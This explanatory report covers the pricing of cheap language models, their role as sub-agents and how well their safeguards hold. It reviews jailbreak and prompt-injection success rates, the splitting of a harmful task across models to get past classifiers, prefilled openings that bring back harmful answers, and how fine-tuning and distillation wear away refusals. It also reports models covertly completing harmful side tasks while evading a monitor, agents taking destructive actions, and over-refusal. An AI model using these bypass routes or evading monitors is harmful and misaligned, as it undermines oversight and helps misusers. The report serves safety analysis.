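# Cheaper language models in agent pipelines: how well their safeguards hold, and misuse by criminals and states

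## What are cheap models, and what do they do in an agent pipeline?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and writes text in reply. Most companies that build these models sell several, at very different prices. A company's flagship is its most capable and most expensive model on general sale. Its cheap models are those it builds or prices for low cost and high volume.

An agent is software that runs a language model in a loop. The model calls a tool, such as a web search, reads the result and chooses the next step, until the task is done. An agent pipeline uses one or more models in this way. Increasingly, an expensive model directs the work while cheap ones do the routine tasks.

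Developers train their models to decline harmful requests and add further protections to the models they run themselves. The cheap models that now do most of the reading may have weaker protections than the flagship. Some of the cheapest are open-weight models, so anyone can download the trained parameters (the weights), run the model privately and alter it. Fraudsters, hackers and armed forces have all taken an interest in these models.

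### Tiers and prices

Developers charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word, with separate rates for input (the text a model reads) and output (the text it writes). Anthropic sells its Claude models in four tiers: Fable at the top, then Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. Haiku 5.5 costs an eightieth as much as Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Pricing* page. OpenAI's prices have the same spread, from GPT-6.2 Astra on its *Flagship models* price list down to GPT-6 Luna, which costs exactly the same as Haiku. GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, costs about the same from Cloudflare, which runs it for paying customers. Z.ai's own list price is identical to Cloudflare's, according to Adi (2026) in *GLM-5.3-Flash pricing*.

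| Model | Developer | Tier | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | Flagship | $8.00 | $40.00 | No |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Flagship | $8.00 | $40.00 | No |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | Cheap | $0.10 | $0.50 | No |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | Cheap | $0.10 | $0.50 | No |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Z.ai | Cheap | $0.15 | $0.50 | Yes |

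These are autumn 2026 prices for short prompts. Haiku costs five times as much once a prompt passes 100,000 tokens, and Luna's input price doubles for long prompts.

Prices this low are recent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* listed the model at $1 and $5 when it came out in October 2025, ten times today's rate. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of Luna's predecessor by roughly 80%, and Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) named cheap Chinese open-weight models as one source of the pressure to do so. In *Small Models Have Arrived*, French-Owen (2026) describes an agent that researched one person's interests and built a page of personalised news. The job cost about $1 on a mid-tier model of the previous generation and about $0.10 on Luna's predecessor.

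Some cheap models are large. Z.ai's *GLM-5.3-Flash* page gives the model 320 billion parameters, but only 18 billion are active at a time, which is a large part of why it costs so little to run. *MiniMax launches M3.1 Flash model* (Riley, 2026) reports that MiniMax, another Chinese developer, charges $0.15 and $0.60 for M3.1 Flash, which has 428 billion parameters. Models of this size need a server with a lot of memory, while a model with 2 billion parameters runs on a laptop. The difference matters for misuse because a person who wants to run a large open-weight model unobserved has to find the hardware first.

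The larger cheap models are also capable. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3-Flash scores 63.4 on DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks. Claude Opus 5.5, whose input price is more than twenty-five times as high, solves about 68%.

### What the flagship keeps and what it hands out

In a pipeline with several models, the orchestrator divides the task and hands out the parts. Each sub-agent receives one part and returns a result. The orchestrator is usually a flagship model or close to it, and the sub-agents are usually cheap models.

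Agents' costs build up because the software sends the model the whole conversation again at every step: the instructions, the earlier steps, and whatever the last tool returned. The conversation keeps growing, so the model has more text to process each time. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, measured eight models on 500 real software bugs and found that an average task used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat about code. Input tokens drove the cost, even after the discount that developers give for text the model has recently processed.

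Most of the money spent on an agent pipeline goes on reading, and most of that reading is easy. *How to cut the cost of running AI agents* (Mane, 2026), an engineer's account of running such systems, divides the work into judgment, which is deciding what is correct, and labour, which is carrying out something already specified. By Mane's test, a step is labour if one can write the check for it before it runs. Otherwise it is judgment and belongs with the flagship model. Searching files, sorting messages, pulling figures out of documents and applying an agreed change to fifty files all count as labour.

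Developers design their cheap models for this role. According to Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* documentation, the model is meant for classification, routing, extraction and sub-agent tasks. The practice dates back to at least October 2025, when Catherine Wu, who manages Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, wrote in a note reposted by the programmer Simon Willison that Haiku 4.5 now powered the sub-agent that explores a user's code.

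*Delegent* (Gu and Lin, 2026) gives the clearest account of how strong and cheap models divide the work. Gu and Lin placed a relay between an unmodified Claude Code and the models, so that a strong model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, led each task while its sub-agents ran on a small open-weight model. On an average DeepSWE task, sub-agents running the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 made about 24 code searches, read about 30 files or parts of files, and ran the tests 12 times. Sol planned the work, decided whether to accept their reports, and wrote the final code.

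Working alone on 30 of the tasks, the small models did poorly. Qwen3.8 solved five, and the 2-billion-parameter MiniCPM5 solved none. Using them as sub-agents barely changed Sol's results. Sol solved 29 of 50 tasks alone, 29 with Qwen3.8 and 30 with MiniCPM5. But Sol needed a short instruction on what to delegate. Without it, the pipeline with MiniCPM5 solved only 22. A weak model can therefore be a useful part of a strong system if something stronger breaks up the work.

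Pipelines also differ in how much they let the cheap model do. Gu and Lin mostly kept code changes with the leader, whereas the instructions in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) encourage the orchestrator to let sub-agents edit files directly. Those instructions also require subtasks to be "concrete, well-defined, and self-contained". This is sensible engineering, but it means that a sub-agent typically starts with a blank context and a short brief, so it has little information for judging the purpose of the whole task.

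### The same job at two prices

Suppose a pipeline has to read 200 web pages and write a report on them. Anthropic estimates that an average page is 2,500 tokens. The model that reads the pages writes a 200-token note on each one, and the flagship model plans the work, reads the notes and writes the report. The table below compares the cost of using Fable 5.2 for everything with the cost of using Haiku 5.5 for the reading and note-taking.

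| Part of the job | Tokens | Fable 5.2 throughout | Haiku 5.5 as sub-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the pages | 500,000 in | $4.00 | $0.05 |
| Writing the notes | 40,000 out | $1.60 | $0.02 |
| Flagship reads the notes | 40,000 in | $0.32 | $0.32 |
| Flagship reads its instructions | 10,000 in | $0.08 | $0.08 |
| Flagship writes the plan and report | 10,000 out | $0.40 | $0.40 |
| **Total** | **600,000** | **$6.40** | **$0.87** |

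Haiku handles nine tenths of the tokens and accounts for seven cents of the bill. The example leaves out search fees, which would be the same either way. It also understates the flagship's cost, because it assumes that each page passes through the model only once. A single agent that read the pages one by one and kept them all in its conversation would re-send about 50 million tokens over the 200 steps. At Fable's discounted rate for repeated text, $0.20 per million tokens, that alone would add about $10.

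Actual savings tend to be smaller. In Gu and Lin's DeepSWE runs, the cost per task fell from $2.11 to $0.81, with Qwen3.8 priced at a commercial rate, but the median time per task rose from 25 minutes to 38. The saving was smaller on short tasks, and delegation occasionally cost more than it saved. Mane adds that delegation saves nothing if the flagship model re-reads everything its sub-agents read.

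If GLM-5.3-Flash did the entire job, including the plan and the report, it would cost about 11 cents, assuming it used as many tokens as Claude. Pipelines include a flagship model because its judgment is better. Someone the flagship refuses to help can easily afford to run the whole job on the cheap model, but the plan and the report will be worse.

### The layers of protection

Developers protect models against misuse in several layers, starting before training and ending with the customer's identity papers.

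A developer first chooses what data to train a model on, and can leave out material that would make it good at something dangerous. Anthropic deliberately kept cybersecurity tasks out of the training of Claude Opus 5, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. A model trained this way may comply with a harmful request but do the task badly.

The developer then gives the finished model refusal training, using examples or written principles to teach it to decline harmful requests. For Opus 5, the principles came from a document Anthropic calls a constitution. Cheap models also get refusal training, and Anthropic tests their safety before release, as its *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* documents.

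Classifiers are programs separate from the main model, though they are often small models themselves. They inspect each incoming request and outgoing answer, and can block either one whether or not the main model refuses.

Account monitoring examines many requests together, which can uncover evidence of fraud that a single request wouldn't show. For example, one account might ask for ten thousand friendly payment reminders, each in the name of a different bank. The developer can then suspend the account.

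Identity checks restrict who can use a model. Through its Trusted Access programme, OpenAI reserves its specialised cybersecurity and life-science models for customers it has approved. These checks apply to the most powerful tools at the expensive end of the range, and OpenAI's price list includes no such condition for Luna.

A person who downloads a model gets only the weights, which retain the effects of data selection and refusal training. The download doesn't include classifiers, account monitoring or identity checks, because these are separate software and staff at the company that runs the model. A host such as Cloudflare can add its own versions of these controls to an open-weight model that it rents out, but a person running the model on private hardware will have only the controls they choose to install.

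People can change even the protections inside a model's weights. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, can teach the model what its developer left out. Refusal removal alters the weights so that the model stops refusing requests. Licences seldom prevent these changes. For example, NVIDIA's catalogue entry for *GLM-5.3-Flash* lists the MIT License, which allows anyone to modify the model and pass it on.

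### Three situations that people confuse

Claims that "cheap models are unsafe" may refer to any of three situations, and evidence about one does not carry over to the others.

A closed cheap model, such as Haiku or Luna, runs only on computers that its developer or a partner controls, so every layer of safeguards can be in force. Customers have no direct access to the weights. Fine-tuning, one of the few official ways to change such a model's behaviour, is disappearing, since OpenAI has closed its fine-tuning service to new users. Anyone who wants harmful help from a closed model has to persuade it or disguise the purpose, and risks losing the account.

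An unmodified copy of an open-weight model, such as GLM-5.3-Flash, has whatever safeguards its developer trained into it. If a user runs it on a private machine, nobody monitors the requests, so the user can reword a refused request as many times as they like.

Third parties remove the refusals from some open-weight models, which the original developers may have trained with care. The behaviour of these altered copies is therefore weak evidence of how well cheap models behave in general, but it shows what people who download them can get, which matters more to a fraudster.

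The distinction also affects how to read a refusal rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model declines. If Haiku is tested through Anthropic's service, its rate may include requests that a classifier stopped. If GLM-5.3-Flash is tested on a laboratory's own machine, its rate reflects only the model's training. The rate for an altered copy mostly measures how thoroughly somebody removed its safeguards.

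### Misuse and prompt injection

Agents also face a separate danger called prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them as though they came from its user. Cheap sub-agents are exposed to this because they do the reading. Mane put a harmless instruction in a README, the text file that introduces a software project, and the local model followed it 16 times out of 20. Developers build defences against prompt injection. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic added classifiers to Haiku 4.5 to detect and filter such attacks.

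The person who runs the pipeline, the operator, is the victim in a prompt injection but intends the harm in misuse. The operator writes the orchestrator's instructions, picks the models, decides what each sub-agent sees and, with open weights, decides which protections exist. The question of whether cheap models keep the safeguards of flagship models is mainly about misuse. A filter against planted text can work well for an honest operator, who has every reason to leave it on, yet do nothing to stop a dishonest one.

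## Do companies' cheap models refuse as often as their flagships?

Anthropic and OpenAI run the same safety tests on their cheap and expensive models and publish the scores side by side. The newest cheap models refuse openly harmful requests about as often as the expensive ones. In OpenAI's results, the gap is much wider when an attacker disguises the request. Both companies also fit the safeguards outside the model to what each model can do, so those safeguards differ between tiers.

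The companies ran most of these tests with the outer safeguards switched off, so the scores mainly reflect refusal training. They also chose the test requests and decided what counted as a safe answer.

### Haiku 5.5 and the larger Claude models

Anthropic (2026) tested its models as agents in two settings. In Claude Code, it gave each model 61 requests that break its usage policy, such as writing malware, and ran each request ten times. It also gave the models 61 sensitive but permitted requests, such as checking a website for weaknesses, to test whether they refused legitimate work. In the other setting, the models controlled a computer in a closed environment and received 112 harmful tasks involving surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse.

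| Model | Malicious coding requests refused | Harmful computer tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.6% | 58.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 84.3% | 82.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85.2% | 79.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.0% | 79.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 88.5% | 87.5% |

Mythos 5.1, one of Anthropic's most advanced models, refused the most, followed by Haiku 5.5 and then Opus 5.5, with a few points between each. These gaps are too small to rank the models with any confidence. Haiku 5.5 led Opus 5.5 by about 20 of 610 runs in the coding test, a gap that two of the 61 requests could account for, and by three or four tasks in the computer test. Its lead over Haiku 4.5, which came out a year earlier, was far larger, at about 108 coding runs and 27 computer tasks.

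Opus 5.5 refuses fewer malicious requests partly because it is more willing to help with security work in general. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate security tasks most often of the models compared, and refused malicious ones least often. Legitimate and malicious security work often involve the same techniques, so a model that helps with ambiguous requests will help some malicious users. Anthropic found the opposite pattern in Sonnet 5, which refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. Haiku 5.5 refused more malicious requests than Haiku 4.5 and also helped with more of the permitted ones (98.9%, up from 88.7%).

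Even so, Haiku 5.5 failed to refuse in about one malicious coding run out of six. This average doesn't show how much persistence would help a user, because that depends on how the failures were spread across the 61 requests. If about ten requests got through every time and the rest never did, repeating a refused request would achieve nothing. If every request had the same one-in-six chance, a user who tried four times would have roughly even odds of getting an answer. The real pattern is probably somewhere in between, and account monitoring matters more the closer it is to the second case.

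Scores are higher in ordinary conversation than in the agent tests. Haiku 5.5 gave a safe response to 99.71% of harmful requests and wrongly refused 0.82% of harmless ones, according to *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026). In Anthropic's election test, it responded safely to all 300 harmful requests, such as requests to spread false information about how to vote. Anthropic also had another model play a user who kept pressing for help over several messages. Through the API, the service that developers use to build Claude into their own products, Haiku 5.5 responded appropriately throughout 99% of these conversations, compared with 93% for Haiku 4.5. The agent tests used different requests, so the drop from 99% to 84% doesn't show exactly how much tools weaken refusals.

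Some of the weak spots depend on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. Haiku 5.5 scored 99.71% with a near-final version of the system prompt that Anthropic uses for Claude on its website. Pogorelec reports that without a system prompt, the model did worse in long conversations about weapons. Anthropic also found weaknesses in conversations about self-harm and eating disorders, and it advises developers who use the API to add their own safeguards. Larger models benefit from a system prompt too. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in its website's prompt improved how Opus 5 handled harmful requests.

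A fraudster running an agent pipeline will leave out the safety instructions that an honest operator can give each sub-agent, so the scores without a system prompt are more realistic for misuse.

Haiku still trails the larger models in resisting prompt injection. Anthropic tested the models on a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with British and American government institutes. Attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 7.1% of the time against Haiku 5.5 and 1.0% against Opus 5.5, compared with 83.2% against the older Haiku 4.5. Most of Haiku 5.5's remaining weakness was in operating a computer through its screen, where attackers succeeded 24.4% of the time, compared with 0.2% in coding. The new version is therefore much safer for operators who want a cheap model to read untrusted pages, though the improvement is somewhat smaller if the model also has to click through them.

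### GPT-6 Luna and disguised requests

OpenAI tests direct requests separately from jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusal training. Its cheapest model, GPT-6 Luna, does well on direct requests. OpenAI published the scores in an appendix on GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which it added in September to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). On a scale where 1 is completely safe, Luna scored 0.985 on the most dangerous biology requests, and the flagship, GPT-6 Astra, scored 0.998. On cybersecurity requests from real chats, Luna scored 0.951 and Astra 0.970. On two sets of simulated agent tasks, the models were within about 0.01 of each other.

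Small differences near the top of the scale can still matter for a company that answers millions of requests. A score of 0.985 leaves 1.5% of the scale as unsafe, about seven times Astra's 0.2%. Both models still refuse nearly all of the worst requests.

Jailbreaks widen the gap in refusal rates between cheap models and flagships. OpenAI assembled a fixed set of prompts that other AI models had written to jailbreak earlier GPT models, and measured how often each model refused to give unsafe help. The refusal rate of GPT-6 Sol, the mid-priced model, usually fell between those of Astra and Luna.

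| Subject of the jailbreak | GPT-5.6 Sol (previous flagship) | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

Of the high-risk biology jailbreaks, 26% worked on Luna and less than 3% on Astra. The previous flagship did far worse than either, but OpenAI notes that this was expected because the prompts were designed to defeat models of its generation. The comparison within the GPT-6 family is fairer. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training, so the models couldn't have learned to recognise its style.

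Luna scored higher than Sol on the cybersecurity prompts, but OpenAI cautions that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse, even when a request is legitimate. Refusing too readily makes a model look safer in a test made up entirely of attacks. The biology results fit OpenAI's explanation, since Luna wrongly refused about 4.2% of harmless biology requests, against 2.2% for Astra.

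Luna's weakness against jailbreaks has at least two possible causes. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* describes the training methods as similar to Astra's, which suggests that the weakness comes from Luna's lower ability. Cheaper models are generally less able to understand when an innocent-looking request has a harmful purpose. But Astra may also have received more safety training, even if the methods were similar. The published scores can't distinguish between these explanations. The cause matters because a developer can add safety training, but may not be able to improve a model's understanding while keeping its price low.

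OpenAI has since updated both of the cheaper models. Its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) accompanied the new ChatGPT versions in October, when paying users got Sol and free users got Luna. According to 鲍's Chinese-language news report, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, OpenAI tested the models with jailbreaks spread over several messages, in which the attacker adapts to each reply. Both resisted these better than GPT-5.6 Sol, however many attempts the attacker had. Sol also resisted 97.13% of prompt injections planted in outside material, and Luna 95.80%. As before, the cheapest model was slightly weaker than the next one up, but the gap was much smaller than the one between Haiku 4.5 and its successors.

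### Does a smaller model refuse less?

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI discloses how many parameters these models have, so price tiers are only a rough guide to size. A model's generation seems to predict its refusals better than its price tier does. Haiku 5.5 is much cheaper than Haiku 4.5, yet its refusal rate for malicious coding requests is nearly 18 percentage points higher.

OpenAI's biology scores show the same thing, and they aren't complicated by jailbreaks aimed at older models. On the most dangerous requests, OpenAI scored GPT-5.6 Sol at 0.943 and GPT-5.6 Luna at 0.946, so the cheapest model of that generation matched its flagship. GPT-6 Luna scored 0.985, about 0.04 higher than both, and that gap is three times the one between GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Astra. Better training therefore improved these scores more than switching to a more expensive model would have.

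Developers of open-weight models make the same choices about refusal training, but their models have no outer safeguards behind it. A jailbreak success rate of 26% would therefore be much more serious for an open-weight model than it is for Luna.

Companies also test whether a model does harmful things on its own initiative, and here smaller models sometimes do better than larger ones. When Anthropic released Haiku 4.5, it reported that the model misbehaved less often than the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, and called it "by this metric, our safest model yet". But a model that rarely misbehaves on its own can still be too willing to help criminals. Haiku 4.5 refused only two thirds of malicious coding requests in Anthropic's later comparison.

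A cheap model can also do less harm because it is less capable. Anthropic tested whether its models could secretly complete a harmful side task during an assigned job without an automated monitor catching them. When the monitor couldn't see the models' reasoning, Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6% of the time on one test and Opus 5.5 succeeded 49%. Haiku's rate was low partly because it often declined to try, but also because the monitor caught most of its attempts. The second reason may not hold as small models improve.

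### Why cheap models get lighter safeguards

Anthropic's classifiers for cybersecurity are less restrictive on Haiku 5.5 than on its other recent models. Pogorelec explains that they allow more kinds of defensive work than Sonnet 5.5's do, but still block penetration testing (breaking into a system to find its weaknesses) and other techniques that mostly help attackers. Security professionals can apply for looser restrictions.

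The reason is that Haiku is much worse at hacking. In a test of multi-stage cyber operations, run with the cybersecurity safeguards off, Opus 5.5 completed 67.6% of the challenges and Sonnet 5.5 completed 46.1%, while a pre-release version of Haiku 5.5 managed only 3.3%. In another test, which used known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, Haiku ran code of its choice in four of 410 attempts.

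Developers' choice of training data can explain part of this difference. Axios' *Anthropic debuts Sonnet 5 for everyday work* (2026) reported that Anthropic hadn't deliberately trained Sonnet 5 on cybersecurity tasks, and that the company presented the model as a lower cyber risk than Opus and Mythos. A developer that doesn't train a model in a skill has less need to restrict how people use it.

Anthropic ties a model's biological safeguards to capability thresholds. Haiku 5.5 is in the CB-1 category, for models that could significantly help someone with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It therefore has filters designed to block such help, the same ones as Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. Opus 5.5 has broader filters that also restrict some biology research with both beneficial and harmful uses. The more expensive Sonnet 5.5 has the same biological safeguards as Haiku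 5.5, so price alone doesn't determine them.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) similarly describes safeguards "adapted to each model's capability profile". GPT-6 Astra reached OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Sol and Luna are one level lower, at "High". In a test on recently disclosed flaws, Astra developed working exploits for up to 31.5%, Sol for 5.5% and Luna for none.

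Luna and Sol kept the safeguards of their GPT-5.6 predecessors. OpenAI added more for Astra, including a system that monitors its tool use for actions outside the user's instructions. Another safeguard, which monitors the model's internal activity as it writes and can pause a dangerous answer, first appeared on GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, the two more expensive models of that generation. OpenAI doesn't list Luna as having this safeguard, so its cheapest model may well lack it.

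### The case for matching safeguards to capability

Safeguards also hinder honest users. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 an unusually wide margin of safety against jailbreaks, but acknowledges that its classifiers still need to block fewer legitimate requests. OpenAI found that Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a proof-of-concept exploit under its standard safeguards, and 92% with the reduced restrictions available to approved users. Defenders use such exploits to check whether a flaw is dangerous. OpenAI also reports that its new monitoring for Astra takes significant computing power. On a model that costs ten cents per million tokens, similar monitoring could easily account for much of the price.

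The benefit of a safeguard depends on what the model could do without it. Suppose, for illustration, that classifiers stopped 95% of attacks attempted with Opus 5.5 and that Haiku 5.5 had no classifiers. Opus completed 67.6% of the multi-stage challenges, so about 3.4% of all attempted attacks would get past the classifiers and succeed. With Haiku, 3.3% would succeed. On these figures, an unprotected Haiku is about as dangerous as a heavily protected Opus, and applying Opus's restrictions to Haiku would mostly inconvenience people doing legitimate work.

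That calculation treats every attempt as equal, but an attacker can afford many more attempts with Haiku, whose input price is less than a thirtieth of Opus 5.5's. Extra attempts could make up for much of Haiku's weakness if it sometimes fails by chance, but they would be wasted on any challenges it can't solve at all. The four successes in 410 attempts on Chrome's flaws are consistent with either explanation for its failures.

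Capability also changes quickly. Anthropic released Haiku 4.5 under a lighter standard of protection than Sonnet 4.5 because, it said, its tests showed only limited risks of the model helping to produce weapons. A year later, Haiku 5.5 needed the CB-1 filters. Capability can also change with updates within a generation. OpenAI's September figure for Luna on SEC-Bench Pro, a test of finding flaws in the large programs that run JavaScript, was 34.2%. The figure for the October version was 48.5%. A company that matches safeguards to capability has to repeat its measurements whenever it updates a model, including the cheap models that attract less attention.

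A more basic problem is that these tests measure only what a model can do alone. Haiku succeeded 3.3% of the time when it had to carry out a whole operation, but agent pipelines let cheap models handle just part of one. In Gu and Lin's programming experiment, the smallest model solved none of the tasks by itself but worked well as a sub-agent. Anthropic offers Haiku 5.5 as a coding sub-agent for Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, so low scores on complete operations may understate what it could contribute to one.

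If Opus 5.5 leads the pipeline, its stricter classifiers examine the plan, so lighter safeguards on the sub-agent matter less. But an operator can make the plan by hand or with an open-weight model and send Haiku only the parts that look harmless. OpenAI considers this possibility in its threat assessment for Astra, which includes users who combine individually permitted steps across accounts, products and tools. OpenAI reviews accounts for suspicious patterns, but it can't see the steps a user gives to another company's model.

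Stricter classifiers on Haiku might not stop such an operator either, because an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3-Flash is about as cheap. If it can do the easy parts as well as Haiku can, an operator blocked on Haiku would just switch to it. This is a reasonable argument for lighter safeguards, but it depends on substitutes being available, not on Haiku being unable to complete an attack alone. The argument would be much weaker for a task on which the closed model was clearly better than any model the operator could download.

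## Does making a model cheaper weaken its safety training?

Making a model cheaper often weakens its safety training, though the effect varies greatly between models and developers can often repair the damage. To cut costs, developers can distil a large model by training a smaller one on its outputs, quantise a model by storing its parameters with fewer bits, or prune it by deleting some parameters. Customers can also fine-tune a small model for one narrow job instead of paying for a large one. Each of these changes can unintentionally affect the model's refusals.

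The scores for Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna already reflect any damage to their safety training, because Anthropic and OpenAI tested the finished models. Open-weight models are a bigger concern, since anyone can compress or retrain a copy and share it without retesting it. Most of the controlled experiments used models with no more than 7 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for cheap models as large as GLM-5.3-Flash.

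### Fine-tuning for an ordinary job

Qi and colleagues drew attention to the problem in 2023 with *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They gave further training to models that had already learned to refuse. Toh and Jain (2026) recount in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that a few harmful examples weakened the refusals, and so did ordinary data with nothing harmful in it. Someone could therefore remove refusals easily on purpose, and a company that trained a chatbot on its own customer service records might make it less safe without noticing.

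*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that training on ordinary data can weaken a model's refusals. The researchers took models that refused nearly every request in HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests from Qi's group, and trained them on just 100 harmless examples. As many as 85.7% of the harmful requests then succeeded. In a comparison test, the same amount of training lowered accuracy on science questions by only about 10%, so someone checking only the model's usefulness could easily miss the change. The 85.7% is a worst case. The researchers had also done the refusal training themselves on the model they studied most closely, and commercial models with more safety training may keep more of their refusals.

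Later studies have disagreed about why harmless data has this effect. One explanation is that a few unusual examples pull the model's parameters in a direction that conflicts with its safety training, in which case removing them should solve the problem. But when Guo and colleagues trained on the examples that conflicted most, on those that conflicted least, and on a random selection, all three did similar damage. Filtering out unusual examples is therefore unlikely to make fine-tuning safe, even though such examples can be enough to break a model's safeguards. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), harmless recordings selected with a similarity measure raised the success rate of jailbreaks from single digits to as much as 87%.

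Other researchers blame aggressive training settings. If they are right, careful developers could avoid some of the damage. Guo and colleagues found some support for this view in tests of LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. LoRA reduced the early loss of refusals, but its protection weakened as the training data grew.

### Why refusals are easy to disturb

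A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. A refusal usually starts with a stock phrase such as "I can't help with that", and the rest of the answer follows from it. Qi and colleagues proposed in 2025 that refusal training mainly changes these first few tokens. The model still has the knowledge to give the harmful answer, so a small change that affects the opening can bring that answer back.

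Researchers have tested this by writing the start of the model's answer for it. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) studied a small Qwen model that almost never complied with a set of plainly harmful requests. When Kaya started its answers with a compliant opening, the model produced harmful content for 18% of the requests, according to an automated judge. The true share is probably higher, because the judge missed many answers that Kaya labelled as harmful. Guo and colleagues instead started answers with a refusal, using models whose refusals had collapsed. This cut the attack success rate by up to 50%, with no further training.

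Guo and colleagues also measured how strongly a model leaned towards refusing or complying at each layer, the successive stages of its calculation. After the 100 harmless examples, the signal for refusing still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for complying grew earlier and ended up stronger. The model still had the information it needed to refuse, but its last layers no longer acted on it. In the final layer, refusals became about 11 times as sensitive to small changes in the parameters, while the science answers became only 1.2 times as sensitive. This would explain why a model can lose its refusals but keep most of its skills.

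### Distillation

A student model learns from the answers its developer has collected from the teacher. If the developer wants a model that programs well, those answers will be about programming, and few of them will be refusals. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating agents on programming problems, and used the plans to help train a smaller model to organise such work. Data like this can train a student to coordinate agents without including examples of how the teacher responds to a request for malware.

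The Chinese company DeepSeek gave its large R1 model a separate stage of safety training, using 106,000 prompts labelled safe or unsafe. It then made small "distilled" models by training existing Llama and Qwen models on about 800,000 of R1's answers. DeepSeek documented no safety training for these small models, according to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025). *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that a distilled R1 model did worse than the original model in every safety test.

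Distillation can also weaken a student model's existing refusals. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) used harmless instructions to distill larger models into three small, safety-trained models from the same families. They did this once in plain text and once in chat format, which adds hidden markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded on two test sets.

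| Student model | Test set | Before | After, plain text | After, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
| Gemma 2, 2B | HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| Gemma 2, 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% |

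The chat format did more damage than plain text in every row. Chat models learn to refuse in this format, so training on harmless answers in the same format probably overwrites more of what they learned. The chat format also improved the students' ordinary answers more than plain text did, which gives developers a reason to use it. On two other test sets, at most 11% of harmful requests succeeded even after distillation in chat format, so the measured damage depends heavily on the test.

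Budathoki and colleagues' results suggest that the combination of teacher and student formats matters more than either format alone, although the researchers conclude that the student's format matters more than the teacher's. When only the teacher or only the student used the chat format, the success rates for Llama and Gemma stayed within 2.3 percentage points of where they started.

Student models can also acquire unsafe behaviour that a developer wouldn't find by inspecting their training data. Researchers call this subliminal learning. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), agents that learned from an unsafe teacher became more likely to take destructive actions when their instructions were ambiguous, although they mostly still obeyed explicit prohibitions.

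### The accusations against Chinese companies

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In their joint advisory (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), the agencies allege that the companies extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, partly through resellers that hid who was querying the models. The accused companies include the developers of GLM-5.3-Flash and M3.1 Flash. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) notes that the agencies accuse Z.ai of collecting data from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus.

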